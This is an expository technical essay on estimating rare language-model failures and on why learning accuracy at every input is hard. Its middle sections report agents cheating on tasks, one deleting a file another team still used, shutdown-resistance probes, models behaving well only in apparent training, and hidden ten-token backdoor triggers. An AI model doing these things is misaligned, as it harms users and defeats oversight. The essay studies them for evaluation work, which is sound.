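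These limits still allow many failures at the scale on which models are used. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. A model that passes a test of 1,000 queries could still fail on three million in a billion. Even a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in a billion queries, and a 99.9 per cent chance after a week at a billion queries a day. This hardly matters if the failure is harmless, but if the output must never occur, the developer needs a way to measure probabilities too small for ordinary testing to detect.

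### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this task low-probability estimation. The researcher has a model M, a formally specified input distribution D and a yes-or-no property C of the output, and wants an efficient estimate of

Pr [ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D.

If the probability of failure is well below 1/n, a random sample of n inputs will almost always contain no failures, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

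Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability that a model gives one particular token its highest score, and so outputs it. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal text and English words in random order, all with independently drawn tokens. To get reference values, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. If a token is never output in that many runs on random inputs, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ on its probability, which is higher than every probability in the test.

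Importance sampling methods draw inputs from a distribution that favours the rare event, then correct for the bias. Suppose the inputs that trigger the token have a total probability of 10⁻⁸, and the new distribution makes each of them ten million times more likely. One sample in ten then triggers the token, each hit is weighted by 10⁻⁷, and the average is 10⁻⁸. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find such a distribution, because gradients indicate which input tokens raise the token's score. One version of their method treats each position in the input separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, using steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training).

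The second family of methods extrapolates from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the last activation vector from each ordinary run, splits it into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors.

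Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, which beat a constant guess. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. A language model could in principle have a failure that is equally hard to trigger by search.

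Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and range of probabilities but searched among activations instead of texts. Their method breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs and calculates a margin for each, which is how far the target token's score is above or below the highest score of any other token. It keeps the 40 per cent with the highest margins and copies them to bring the number back to 2,000. It then spreads the copies out with small random moves that must follow a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations and can't take any vector's margin below the current cutoff. The cutoff rises and the cycle repeats until the target token has the highest score. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. At 40 per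 cent per round, a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

In Parulekar and Liu's tests, importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. QLD overestimates, most of all for the rarest events. The new method has less overall bias, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. These underestimates seem to come mainly from the fitted distribution. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low, and that number rose to 11 when the researchers replaced the heavy-tailed distribution with a normal one. The estimates therefore depend heavily on an assumption about extreme activations, which ordinary runs almost never produce.

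How much these errors matter depends on the use of the estimate. An overestimate leads to false alarms and wasted checks, while an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model with a real fault. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule, the Itakura–Saito loss, takes this into account. For a true probability r and an estimate s, it is

r/s − ln(r/s) − 1.

An estimate 1,000 times too high has a loss of about 6, while one 1,000 times too low has a loss of about 992. Parulekar and Liu built an adjustable version of the loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. In the setting that treats overestimates and underestimates equally, both errors have a loss of about 59. The ranking by average loss, where lower is better, flips.

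| Model | New method, even penalties | QLD, even penalties | New method, underestimates cost more | QLD, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Importance sampling did far worse than either method in this comparison, contrary to Wu and Hilton's ranking. The two teams treated zeros differently. Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which turns zeros into small positive numbers. This adjustment is impossible in real use, where the true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

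The new method leads when overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, but that lead is fragile. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, so the reference value has a standard error of 48 per cent. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, their method no longer beat QLD on every model. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token. They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for auditing catastrophic failures.

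All these experiments concern a single output token from a very small model. Parulekar and Liu describe how Angell and colleagues (2026) study complete answers, estimating how often one fixed prompt yields a harmful completion. That team samples from a version of the model that they have steered towards harm, then reweights the results.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues also start from the probability that a given query produces a bad output, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have a small positive elicitation probability. They measure these probabilities on a small evaluation set and extrapolate to estimate the highest one in a larger set.

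Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory describes how the largest of many random draws behaves, and in one of its standard cases −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n. A plot of ln(−ln Q(n)) against ln n is then a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest values in the evaluation set. Suppose, for example, that Q is 10⁻⁶ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁵ at n = 1,000. This tenfold increase in n multiplies −log₁₀ Q by 5/6, from 6 to 5. Two more tenfold increases, to n = 100,000, reduce it to about 3.5, so the forecast for Q is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁴.

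In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, intended to draw out harmful information. They computed the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one specified harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

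Across all the sizes of evaluation and deployment sets tested, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to the whole evaluation set. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of forecasts were within one order, the rest must have missed by more than three orders on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore has about a one in three chance of underestimating the worst query, sometimes by a great deal.

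A forecast of the worst query can also miss risk that is spread across many queries. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, none of them looks alarming, but the chance of at least one bad output is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 evaluation queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Other tests covered requests with no attacker. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine) and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

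The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, because checking them requires running the larger set too. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a jump of six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it that far.

### The input distribution behind every estimate

Each of these methods assumes a fixed input distribution that the researcher can specify or sample from. Wu and Hilton need to specify it exactly, and importance sampling requires the probability of each input. Parulekar and Liu can work from samples, but they would have to refit their distribution of activations for each new input distribution. Jones and colleagues also need only samples, but the evaluation and deployment queries must come from the same distribution. They assume that attackers don't adapt to the model, but acknowledge that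 real attackers may, and that users may find new uses for it. Applying the forecasts to live traffic would reduce the mismatch between evaluation and deployment queries, but only after deployment has begun.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way around this for a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. A researcher could choose an input distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate the average chance of a catastrophic output under it. If the estimate were reliable and lower than the probability of the least likely input, it would guarantee that no deployment input could cause a catastrophe. With 100-token prompts, however, this requires distinguishing a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ from zero, and the methods above already perform poorly at 10⁻⁹.

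Published failure rates for current models are also averages over a distribution, though the tester chooses it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a rate for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, which Gray Swan defines as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments and each variant runs five times. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

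A difference that large reflects a real difference between the two models on these tasks, but neither figure is the probability of cheating on a given customer's task. An agent would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see a rate of 20 per cent, and most other companies would see none. The average gives every scenario a weight of 1/25, however often such tasks come up in practice. A variant with no cheating in five runs could also still have a high cheating rate, since the 95 per cent upper limit is 45 per cent (by the exact formula, because 3/n is a poor approximation for so small an n).

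Cheating rates vary between scenarios. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published rates of attempted cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the counts behind them, including 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The 14.1 per cent is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent, because the models, tasks and definitions of cheating all differ.

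The headline of Cawley's news report *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) carries a quotation that extends the Gray Swan results to higher-stakes settings. An average over 25 ordinary tasks can't establish that claim, though it may be right. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 supports it more directly. In that research, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes it, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

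## Why accuracy at every input usually cannot be learned from samples

The number of samples needed to learn a neural network to a small average error grows polynomially with the network's size. Learning it to a small error at every input can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, the number of coordinates in each input. Berner and colleagues proved this even for an algorithm designed for targets that are ReLU networks on the unit cube, with L layers (at least three) of at most 3d neurons and no weight larger than c. The algorithm can query the target's exact value at points it chooses, using earlier answers to choose later points. It can also use randomness and unlimited computing time.

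If such a learner recovers every network in the class to within ε at every input, the number of samples m must satisfy

m ≥ (Ω/(32dε))^d, where Ω = c^L × (3d)^(L−1)/48.

For ε = 1/1024, the bound simplifies to (2 × c^L × (3d)^(L−2))^d. With d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, it is about 10¹⁶⁰. These networks are tiny by current standards, with 45 neurons in each hidden layer and about 11,000 weights.

There is also an upper bound on the number of samples needed. A limit on the weights limits how steep a network can be, so a learner can sample the target at the centre of each cell in a fine grid and use that value for the whole cell. This works with (d × c^L × (3d)^(L−1)/ε)^d samples. The upper and lower bounds depend on ε, c and L in the same way, but they differ by a factor of (1536d²)^d. In the example the upper bound is about 10²⁴³, so the exact number of samples needed is unknown, but any number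 in this range is too large to collect.

### How a small network hides a spike

The lower bound rests on a function that is zero almost everywhere. For a single coordinate t, two ReLU neurons can compute

½ max(0, t − y + 1/M) − max(0, t − y).

This is zero up to y − 1/M, rises to a peak of 1/(2M) at y, then falls, crossing zero again at y + 1/M. Multiplying by 2M gives a tent Λ with a peak of 1. One tent for each coordinate, added together and passed through another ReLU, gives

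max(0, Λ(x₁) + … + Λ(x_d) − (d − 1)).

No tent exceeds 1, so this expression is positive only where all d tents are positive. The result is a spike around the point y = (y₁, …, y_d) that is zero outside a cube of side 2/M.

The limit on the weights prevents the network from multiplying by 2M directly, so it has to build the spike's height through the remaining layers. If every weight can be as large as c, each extra layer of width B can multiply the signal by cB. In the example with d = 15, a spike that extends only 10⁻⁶ either side of its centre can still be 5,900 high.

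We can divide the cube into cells, each large enough to hold a spike. Five cells along each of 15 axes make about 30 billion cells, so a billion samples leave at least 96 per cent of them empty. If the learner's queries all return zero, the target may be zero everywhere, or it may have a spike, pointing up or down, in one of the empty cells. The queries return the same values in every case, so even an adaptive learner makes the same queries and returns the same function. If the spike has height h, that function must be wrong by at least h at the spike's centre, either when the spike points up or when it points down.

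Random queries don't help. Most cells stay empty wherever the queries land, so the expected error, averaged over all possible spike locations, is still a fixed fraction of h. For at least one location, the expected error must be at least that average.

### Why the average stays cheap

Missing a spike of height h in one of the 30 billion cells adds at most about 6 × 10⁻⁶ × h to the L2 error under a uniform distribution, because each cell has so little volume. For the L^p norm, Berner and colleagues prove only that the error with m samples and d inputs is at least a constant times m^(−1/p − 1/d). With 15 inputs, halving this lower bound takes 3.4 times as many samples if p = 2, but 32,768 times as many in the sup norm.

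Grohs and colleagues found the same limit of 1/p + 1/d on the exponent for the larger class of functions that ReLU networks approximate well, however quickly the approximation improves with network size. They also studied neural operators, which map one function to another, such as a fluid's initial state to a later one. When the error is measured in the sup norm over a compact set of input functions, no learning method can guarantee that it falls as a power of the number of samples, even with a very small exponent.

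For average error, a polynomial number of samples is enough because a class of small networks contains relatively few substantially different functions. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, counted how many functions are needed for every network with bounded weights to be within ε of at least one of them. For a fixed architecture with S parameters and H hidden neurons, this number grows as ε^−(S−H). Sample bounds for average error use its logarithm, which is only about (S − H) × ln(1/ε). In the example, S is 11,116 and H is 270, so S − H is 10,846.

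By the previous section's count for 32-bit weights, a network that fits about 25 million random samples exactly will almost certainly agree with the target on at least 99 per cent of the cube. The figure of 10¹⁶⁰ is for agreement at every point of the cube and assumes weights of unlimited precision, but rounding the weights would not bring it anywhere near 25 million. Neither figure accounts for the computation needed to find an exact fit, which may be infeasible.

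### Spikes in trained networks

The one-dimensional fit in the first section, whose largest error was far above its average, shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of failure. Berner and colleagues also ran a larger test. They generated 80 "teacher" networks with random weights, 40 with one input and 40 with three, and trained 8,640 "student" networks to copy them using between 100 and 100,000 samples. They estimated each student's error using 16.8 million random points.

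The largest errors were clearly above the L1 and L2 errors, and with one input they seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples grew. In one fit from 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about seven times the L2 error, because the teacher had spikes between the samples. Nobody had added those spikes deliberately, which suggests that such spikes also occur outside the constructions in the proof. However, the results are for the worst of the 40 teachers, and three inputs are too few to test for exponential growth.

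### Smooth targets

Classical statistics found a much smaller difference between the norms. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considered noisy observations of a target with β derivatives. Under regularity conditions, the best possible error from n samples is of order n^(−r) in every L^q norm with finite q, and (ln n/n)^r in the sup norm, where

r = β/(2β + d).

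Measuring error in the sup norm therefore worsens the error rate by only a logarithmic factor. The same rates apply to Hölder classes, which bound the size of the derivatives and allow β to be a fraction. For β = 2 and a million samples, ignoring constants, the rates are as follows.

| Input dimension | L2 error | Sup error | Increase in samples that halves the L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 6-fold |
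| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 128-fold |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold |

In high dimension the choice of norm hardly matters for this class, because learning is hopeless in both.

Stone's result and the lower bound for networks differ because the two classes allow different bumps. A limit on the derivatives keeps a bump of width w to a height of about w^β but allows any number of bumps. In *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025) prove their lower bound for noisy data using targets with a bump in every cell, some pointing up and some down. Because of the noise, the learner can't tell which way the bumps point, so it is wrong over much of the cube and its average error is about as large as its largest error. A small ReLU network can make a very tall spike but has enough neurons for only a few, so a learner that misses one barely changes its average error.

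The gap between the norms returns when the derivatives are bounded only on average, because the target can then be very rough in a small region. Suppose a target has two inputs, and its derivatives up to second order are bounded in the L2 norm. For m exact samples, DeVore and colleagues give a best possible L2 error of order 1/m and a best possible sup error of order 1/√m. Ignoring constants, 10,000 samples give an L2 error of 10⁻⁴ and a sup error of 10⁻².

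### Estimators with sup-norm guarantees

Statisticians have proved sup-norm convergence for several older methods, including kernel, wavelet and Gaussian process estimators. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) explains that the proofs mostly use the fact that these estimators are weighted sums of basis functions, with only the weights fitted by least squares.

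In linear regression, a small average error also limits the largest error, because the difference between two linear functions is itself linear and can't be large at one point and negligible everywhere else. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an inequality that limits the largest error to 13.4 times the L2 error for a linear function of 15 inputs spread uniformly over the unit cube. A deep network learns its basis functions as well as their weights, so this inequality does not apply.

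Ding and colleagues proved that ReLU networks fitted by least squares can have a sup error of order n^(−1/(d+1)) or worse, however smooth the target is. This holds even if the inputs are uniform, the noise is bounded and the slopes of the fitted networks stay bounded. For input dimension d = 10 and smoothness β = 10, the same networks can reach the optimal L2 rate of n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, a million samples then give an L2 error of 0.01, but the sup error can be 0.28 or more, whereas Stone's rate would allow about 0.024. Other estimators do better on the same targets, so the large sup error is due to this combination of network and training method. Ding and colleagues obtain better sup-norm rates with smooth activations such as SiLU and GELU when the target is composed of functions of a few variables each.

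Imaizumi instead changed the training method. Ordinary adversarial training finds the point within a distance h of each training input where the network's output is furthest from the label, then adjusts the network to reduce that difference. Imaizumi proved that in some cases this leaves the average error above a fixed level however many samples there are, because the method moves the input without changing its label and so penalises the network for slopes that the target also has.

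The correction replaces the label with a preliminary estimate of the target at the moved input, such as the average label of its nearest neighbours. The trained network then reaches Stone's sup-norm rate for Hölder targets, up to logarithmic factors. If the data have a density above some positive minimum everywhere in the cube, any point where the error is large lies within h of some of the training inputs, so the search can find it. The preliminary estimate must already converge at the required rate in the sup norm, so adversarial training only gives the network a guarantee that the estimate already had. The error bound also includes a factor of h^(−d), which is about 3.5 × 10¹³ for h = 1/8 and d = 15.

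In Imaizumi's simulations, with one, two and seven inputs and up to 1,600 samples, the corrected method reduced the largest error steadily in nearly all cases. Least squares improved more slowly or not at all. The simulations measured the largest error over 10,000 random points, so they could have missed narrow spikes.

A sup-norm guarantee from noisy data also requires some smoothing of the labels. A function that fits every noisy label exactly has a sup error at least as large as the largest noise term, as Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*. With a million samples and normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, the largest noise term is about 0.5. The average error can still be small if the function returns quickly to the target between samples.

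Hong and colleagues give a formula that avoids both this problem and the uncertainties of training. It averages the labels near each of many reference points, then combines the averages using a known limit on the target's slope. An explicit ReLU network computes the result exactly. If the slope limit is 1 and the input set has dimension s, about ε^−(s+2) samples are enough for an error of order ε at every input with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1 and s = 15 this is 10¹⁷ samples, and the network needs weights in proportion to the number of samples. If the inputs fill only a three-dimensional set, the number of samples falls to 100,000, but the guarantee covers only that set, and a shifted or adversarial input may lie outside it.

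A sup-norm guarantee, where available, also limits the damage from small attacks on the input. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) showed that the best possible sup error under attack is of the order of the best possible sup error without an attack plus the most that a target in the class can change under the perturbation. For targets with slopes of at most 1, moving the input by 0.01 adds at most about 0.01. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) extends the analysis to average errors and a wider range of attacks.

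### Targets that escape the bound

Exact values at m points determine a one-variable polynomial of degree below m, because the difference between two distinct polynomials of this kind has at most m − 1 zeros. Berner and colleagues note similar results for polynomials in many variables with only a few terms, and for some reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, which are function spaces whose norm limits the value at every point. In all these classes, a function that is zero at enough well-chosen samples must be small everywhere.

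Prior knowledge can also make it possible to learn a network that is accurate at every input. If a learner knows that a polynomial with few terms approximates the target well, it can fit the polynomial and then build a network that computes it. Berner and colleagues point out that this is very different from ordinary deep learning, because the polynomial fixes most of the network's weights in advance.

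Targets that depend on the input only through a few weighted sums of its coordinates are also much easier to learn, at least on average. According to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025), a number of samples roughly proportional to d is enough for generic targets of this kind. In its experiments, the number of samples needed for a given test error was d^α, with α falling towards 1 as d increased. Test error is an average, so this result shows that structure can prevent the number of samples needed from growing exponentially with d in the L2 norm, but not whether it can do so in the sup norm.

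### How far the worst case applies

The theorem guarantees that for every algorithm there is some network on which it does badly. Berner and colleagues leave open whether algorithms also do badly on typical networks, or on targets that anyone wants to learn. They prove the theorem only for ReLU, and expect other activations to need substantially different methods.

The figure of 10¹⁶⁰ depends heavily on how steep the networks in the class may be. The limits on weights and width allow slopes of up to about 4 × 10¹². If the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 1, no slope exceeds 1 and the lower bound becomes (1/(768dε))^d. For d = 15, this bound is less than one sample unless ε is below about 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the theorem gives no useful bound for such networks at ordinary tolerances.

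Limiting the slope doesn't make the problem easy. A function of 15 inputs with slope at most 1 can have a bump 0.1 high in a cell 0.2 wide, so any learner that guarantees an error below 0.1 needs at least one sample in each of the 5¹⁵ cells, or about 30 billion samples. A grid of 20 points per axis, about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples, is enough. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the minimum is about 10⁵⁴⁸ samples. A learner has to rule out isolated bumps in some other way.

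For many natural tasks, it seems reasonable to assume that the target has no isolated spikes. Hardly anyone believes, for example, that the correct label for photographs of cats changes inside a few tiny, isolated regions of image space. The theorem does not prevent a learner from using such knowledge, but the knowledge has to be specific enough. The lower bound applies to any class that contains some function u₀ and every function formed by adding to u₀ a small multiple of a network in the original class. Knowing the target's general shape is therefore not enough if spikes on top of that shape remain possible.

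The worst case matters more for an auditor who can query a trained network but can't see its weights. The unknown function is then the network itself, and what the auditor knows about the task doesn't rule out spikes introduced by training or a malicious developer. The same counting argument applies to text. A model might behave normally except when a prompt contains one particular string of ten tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ such strings. No feasible number of queries can rule them all out. An auditor who can inspect the weights is not subject to this limit, because the theorem covers only learners who see only the function's values.

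## When smoothness turns average accuracy into accuracy at each point

A narrow spike in the error adds almost nothing to its average. But if the error can change only gradually from one input to the next, a large error at one point means fairly large errors around it, so the average limits the maximum.

Let e(x) = |f(x) − g(x)| on the unit cube with d coordinates, and suppose that moving every coordinate by at most r changes e by at most Kr. K is then a Lipschitz constant of the error in the max metric. Let M be the largest error and x* a point where it occurs. Within a distance of M/(2K) from x*, the error is still at least M/2. If M ≤ 2K, the inputs that close to x* fill a volume of at least (M/(2K))^d, even if x* is a corner of the cube. For uniformly distributed data and an L2 error of ε, it follows that

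ε² ≥ (M/2)² × (M/(2K))^d,

and solving for M gives

M ≤ 2(K^d ε²)^(1/(d+2)).

If M is greater than 2K, the error exceeds M/2 everywhere, so M is below 2ε.

The bound from this proof is slightly loose. Among all errors with peak M and Lipschitz constant K, the one with the smallest mean square is a tent with its peak in a corner of the cube. Setting its mean square equal to ε² gives the largest possible error, ((d+1)(d+2)K^d ε²/2)^(1/(d+2)), as long as this is at most K. The table uses K = 1, and its two middle columns use ε = 0.001.

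| Input dimension | Bound on the largest error | Largest error actually possible | L2 error needed to keep every error below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵³ |

With K = 1, the error varies by at most 1 across the cube and is at most 0.001 somewhere, so it cannot exceed 1.001. For 100 inputs, the bound of 1.75 is therefore weaker than this simple bound, and even the exact figure of 0.95 allows a nearly total failure.

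K is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants of f and g. We can bound the constant of the network g using its weights, but any bound on the constant of the target f is an assumption about the task. In high dimensions, the bound on M grows almost in proportion to K.

### How much data lies nearby

If the data are not uniform but have a density of at least c everywhere in the cube, the mean squared error under P is at least c times the mean squared error under uniform data, so ε²/c replaces ε² in the bound. Imaizumi assumes such a minimum density in the sup-norm theorem of the previous section, and the assumption is common in statistical theory.

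Real data seldom meet the condition. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the pixel cube contains no photographs. Even mild unevenness in each coordinate weakens the bound. If ten coordinates are independent and the density of each falls to 0.5 somewhere, the joint density falls to about 0.001, and the bound for d = 10 rises from 0.63 to 1.1, which is again worse than the trivial limit.

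The same argument works if the data lie on a surface of lower dimension s. Suppose every ball of radius r around a point of the support has probability at least c × r^s. Then M ≤ 2(K^s ε²/c)^(1/(s+2)) on the support. For s = 3, K = c = 1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.13, however many coordinates the inputs have. The guarantee is useful for rare inputs on the surface, but it doesn't cover inputs off the surface.

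For a single input, Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, worked out how accuracy follows the data from place to place. Their estimator is the least-squares fit among all functions with slope at most 1, and the target's slope must be slightly smaller. With n noisy samples, the error at x is with high probability at most a constant times t, where t solves

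t² × P([x − t, x + t]) = (ln n)/n.

The left side is a squared error multiplied by the probability of the neighbourhood where the slope limit forces that error to persist, as in the derivation above. If the density p varies smoothly and is not too small, t is about (ln n/(n p(x)))^(1/3). For a million samples, ignoring constants, t is 0.024 where the density is 1 and 0.052 where it is 0.1. If the density is zero at a single point and grows with the squared distance from it, t is still only about 0.11 at that point, because nearby data also constrain the estimate. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov also proved that no method can improve these rates by more than a constant factor.

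### Beyond the support

Outside the support, a slope limit means the error can grow by at most K for each unit of distance from the data. The architecture and training procedure, not the training data, determine which function within that bound the user gets.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the outermost pieces of a ReLU network, which are linear, tend to begin just outside the training data. They proved that the slope of an extremely wide two-layer network trained with tiny gradient steps approaches a constant along a ray from the origin, and that the difference from that constant shrinks like 1/t at distance t. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

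In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to fit x² on the interval from −3 to 3, then tested them outside it. All of them fitted the function almost exactly within the interval. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. Its error is then (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4, 9 at x = 6 and nearly 39,000 at x = 200. A sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU, which is standard in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the target is 40,000. A single GELU neuron flattens out on one side, but the network contained neurons facing both ways, so it grew almost linearly in both directions.

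ReLU networks can also extrapolate correctly. The target |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a network trained on an interval around 0 fits both and extends them with almost no error. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for linear targets, provided the training data cover every direction from the origin. When they held one coordinate constant in training or restricted its sign, the error outside the data was much larger. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight pieces, but Rocha and colleagues point out that a network trained on three teeth will not produce the other forty-seven.

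Rocha and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is plausible if the answer must be exact at any distance from the training data, but too strong if a small error within a bounded region is enough, because the polynomial fits described below achieve that without reproducing the target exactly. Rocha and colleagues also cite Kang and colleagues, who found on eight data sets that networks with high-dimensional inputs drift towards a constant prediction as the inputs become less familiar, so networks don't always continue their last slope.

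### An unseen combination of bits

The same freedom exists when inputs are discrete. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained a transformer on strings of 15 bits, each 1 or −1. In one experiment the target was the product of two of the bits, x₀x₁, and the training set contained every string except those in which both bits were −1. On the other three combinations the product equals x₀ + x₁ − 1, and the transformer learned a function very close to this sum. When both bits are −1, the product is 1 and the sum is −3.

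The transformer could have fitted the data equally well with the product. Abbe and colleagues call its tendency to avoid it a min-degree bias. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. Among the functions that fit the data, training tends to find the one with the least weight on products of many bits. They proved this for some simpler models, including certain linear networks, and observed it in transformers. Other architectures and very large learning rates weaken the bias.

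The bias can cause large errors on longer or harder cases. Suppose the target is the product of all 15 bits and the training strings contain at most six −1s. A function built from products of at most six bits fits these data perfectly. By a bound that Abbe and colleagues proved, its mean squared test error is more than 9 million, although every correct answer is 1 or −1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a related result for positions that training never uses. The min-degree solution ignores those positions, so it fails on longer inputs whose answers depend on them.

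### Wasserstein bounds

A slope limit becomes a bound on average error under a shift if the user knows how far the inputs have moved. The Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average distance over which probability must travel to turn P into Q. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, give the bound

E_Q |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ E_P |f(x) − g(x)| + (Lip(f) + Lip(g)) × W₁(P, Q),

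where Lip denotes a Lipschitz constant, here for ordinary straight-line distance. To prove it, pair each shifted input with the training input from which its probability came. The error at the two points differs by at most Lip(f) + Lip(g) times the distance between them, and averaging over all pairs gives the result. Guerra and colleagues also prove a version for squared error, with a constant that grows with the typical size of the inputs.

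The bound is most useful for small displacements. If sensor drift shifts every reading by 0.01 and both slopes are at most 1, the mean absolute error rises by at most 0.02. This holds even if every new reading lies outside the old support, where a bound based on density ratios would not apply.

For larger shifts, the added term makes up most of the bound. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on the unit cube with 100 coordinates, and each side of the cube grows by 10 per cent at test time. The Wasserstein distance is then about 0.58. With slopes of 1, the bound allows an extra mean error of about 1.15, which is uninformative if f and g take values between 0 and 1, since their error can't exceed 1 anyway. More training data would not fix this, because the added term stays the same even when the training error is zero.

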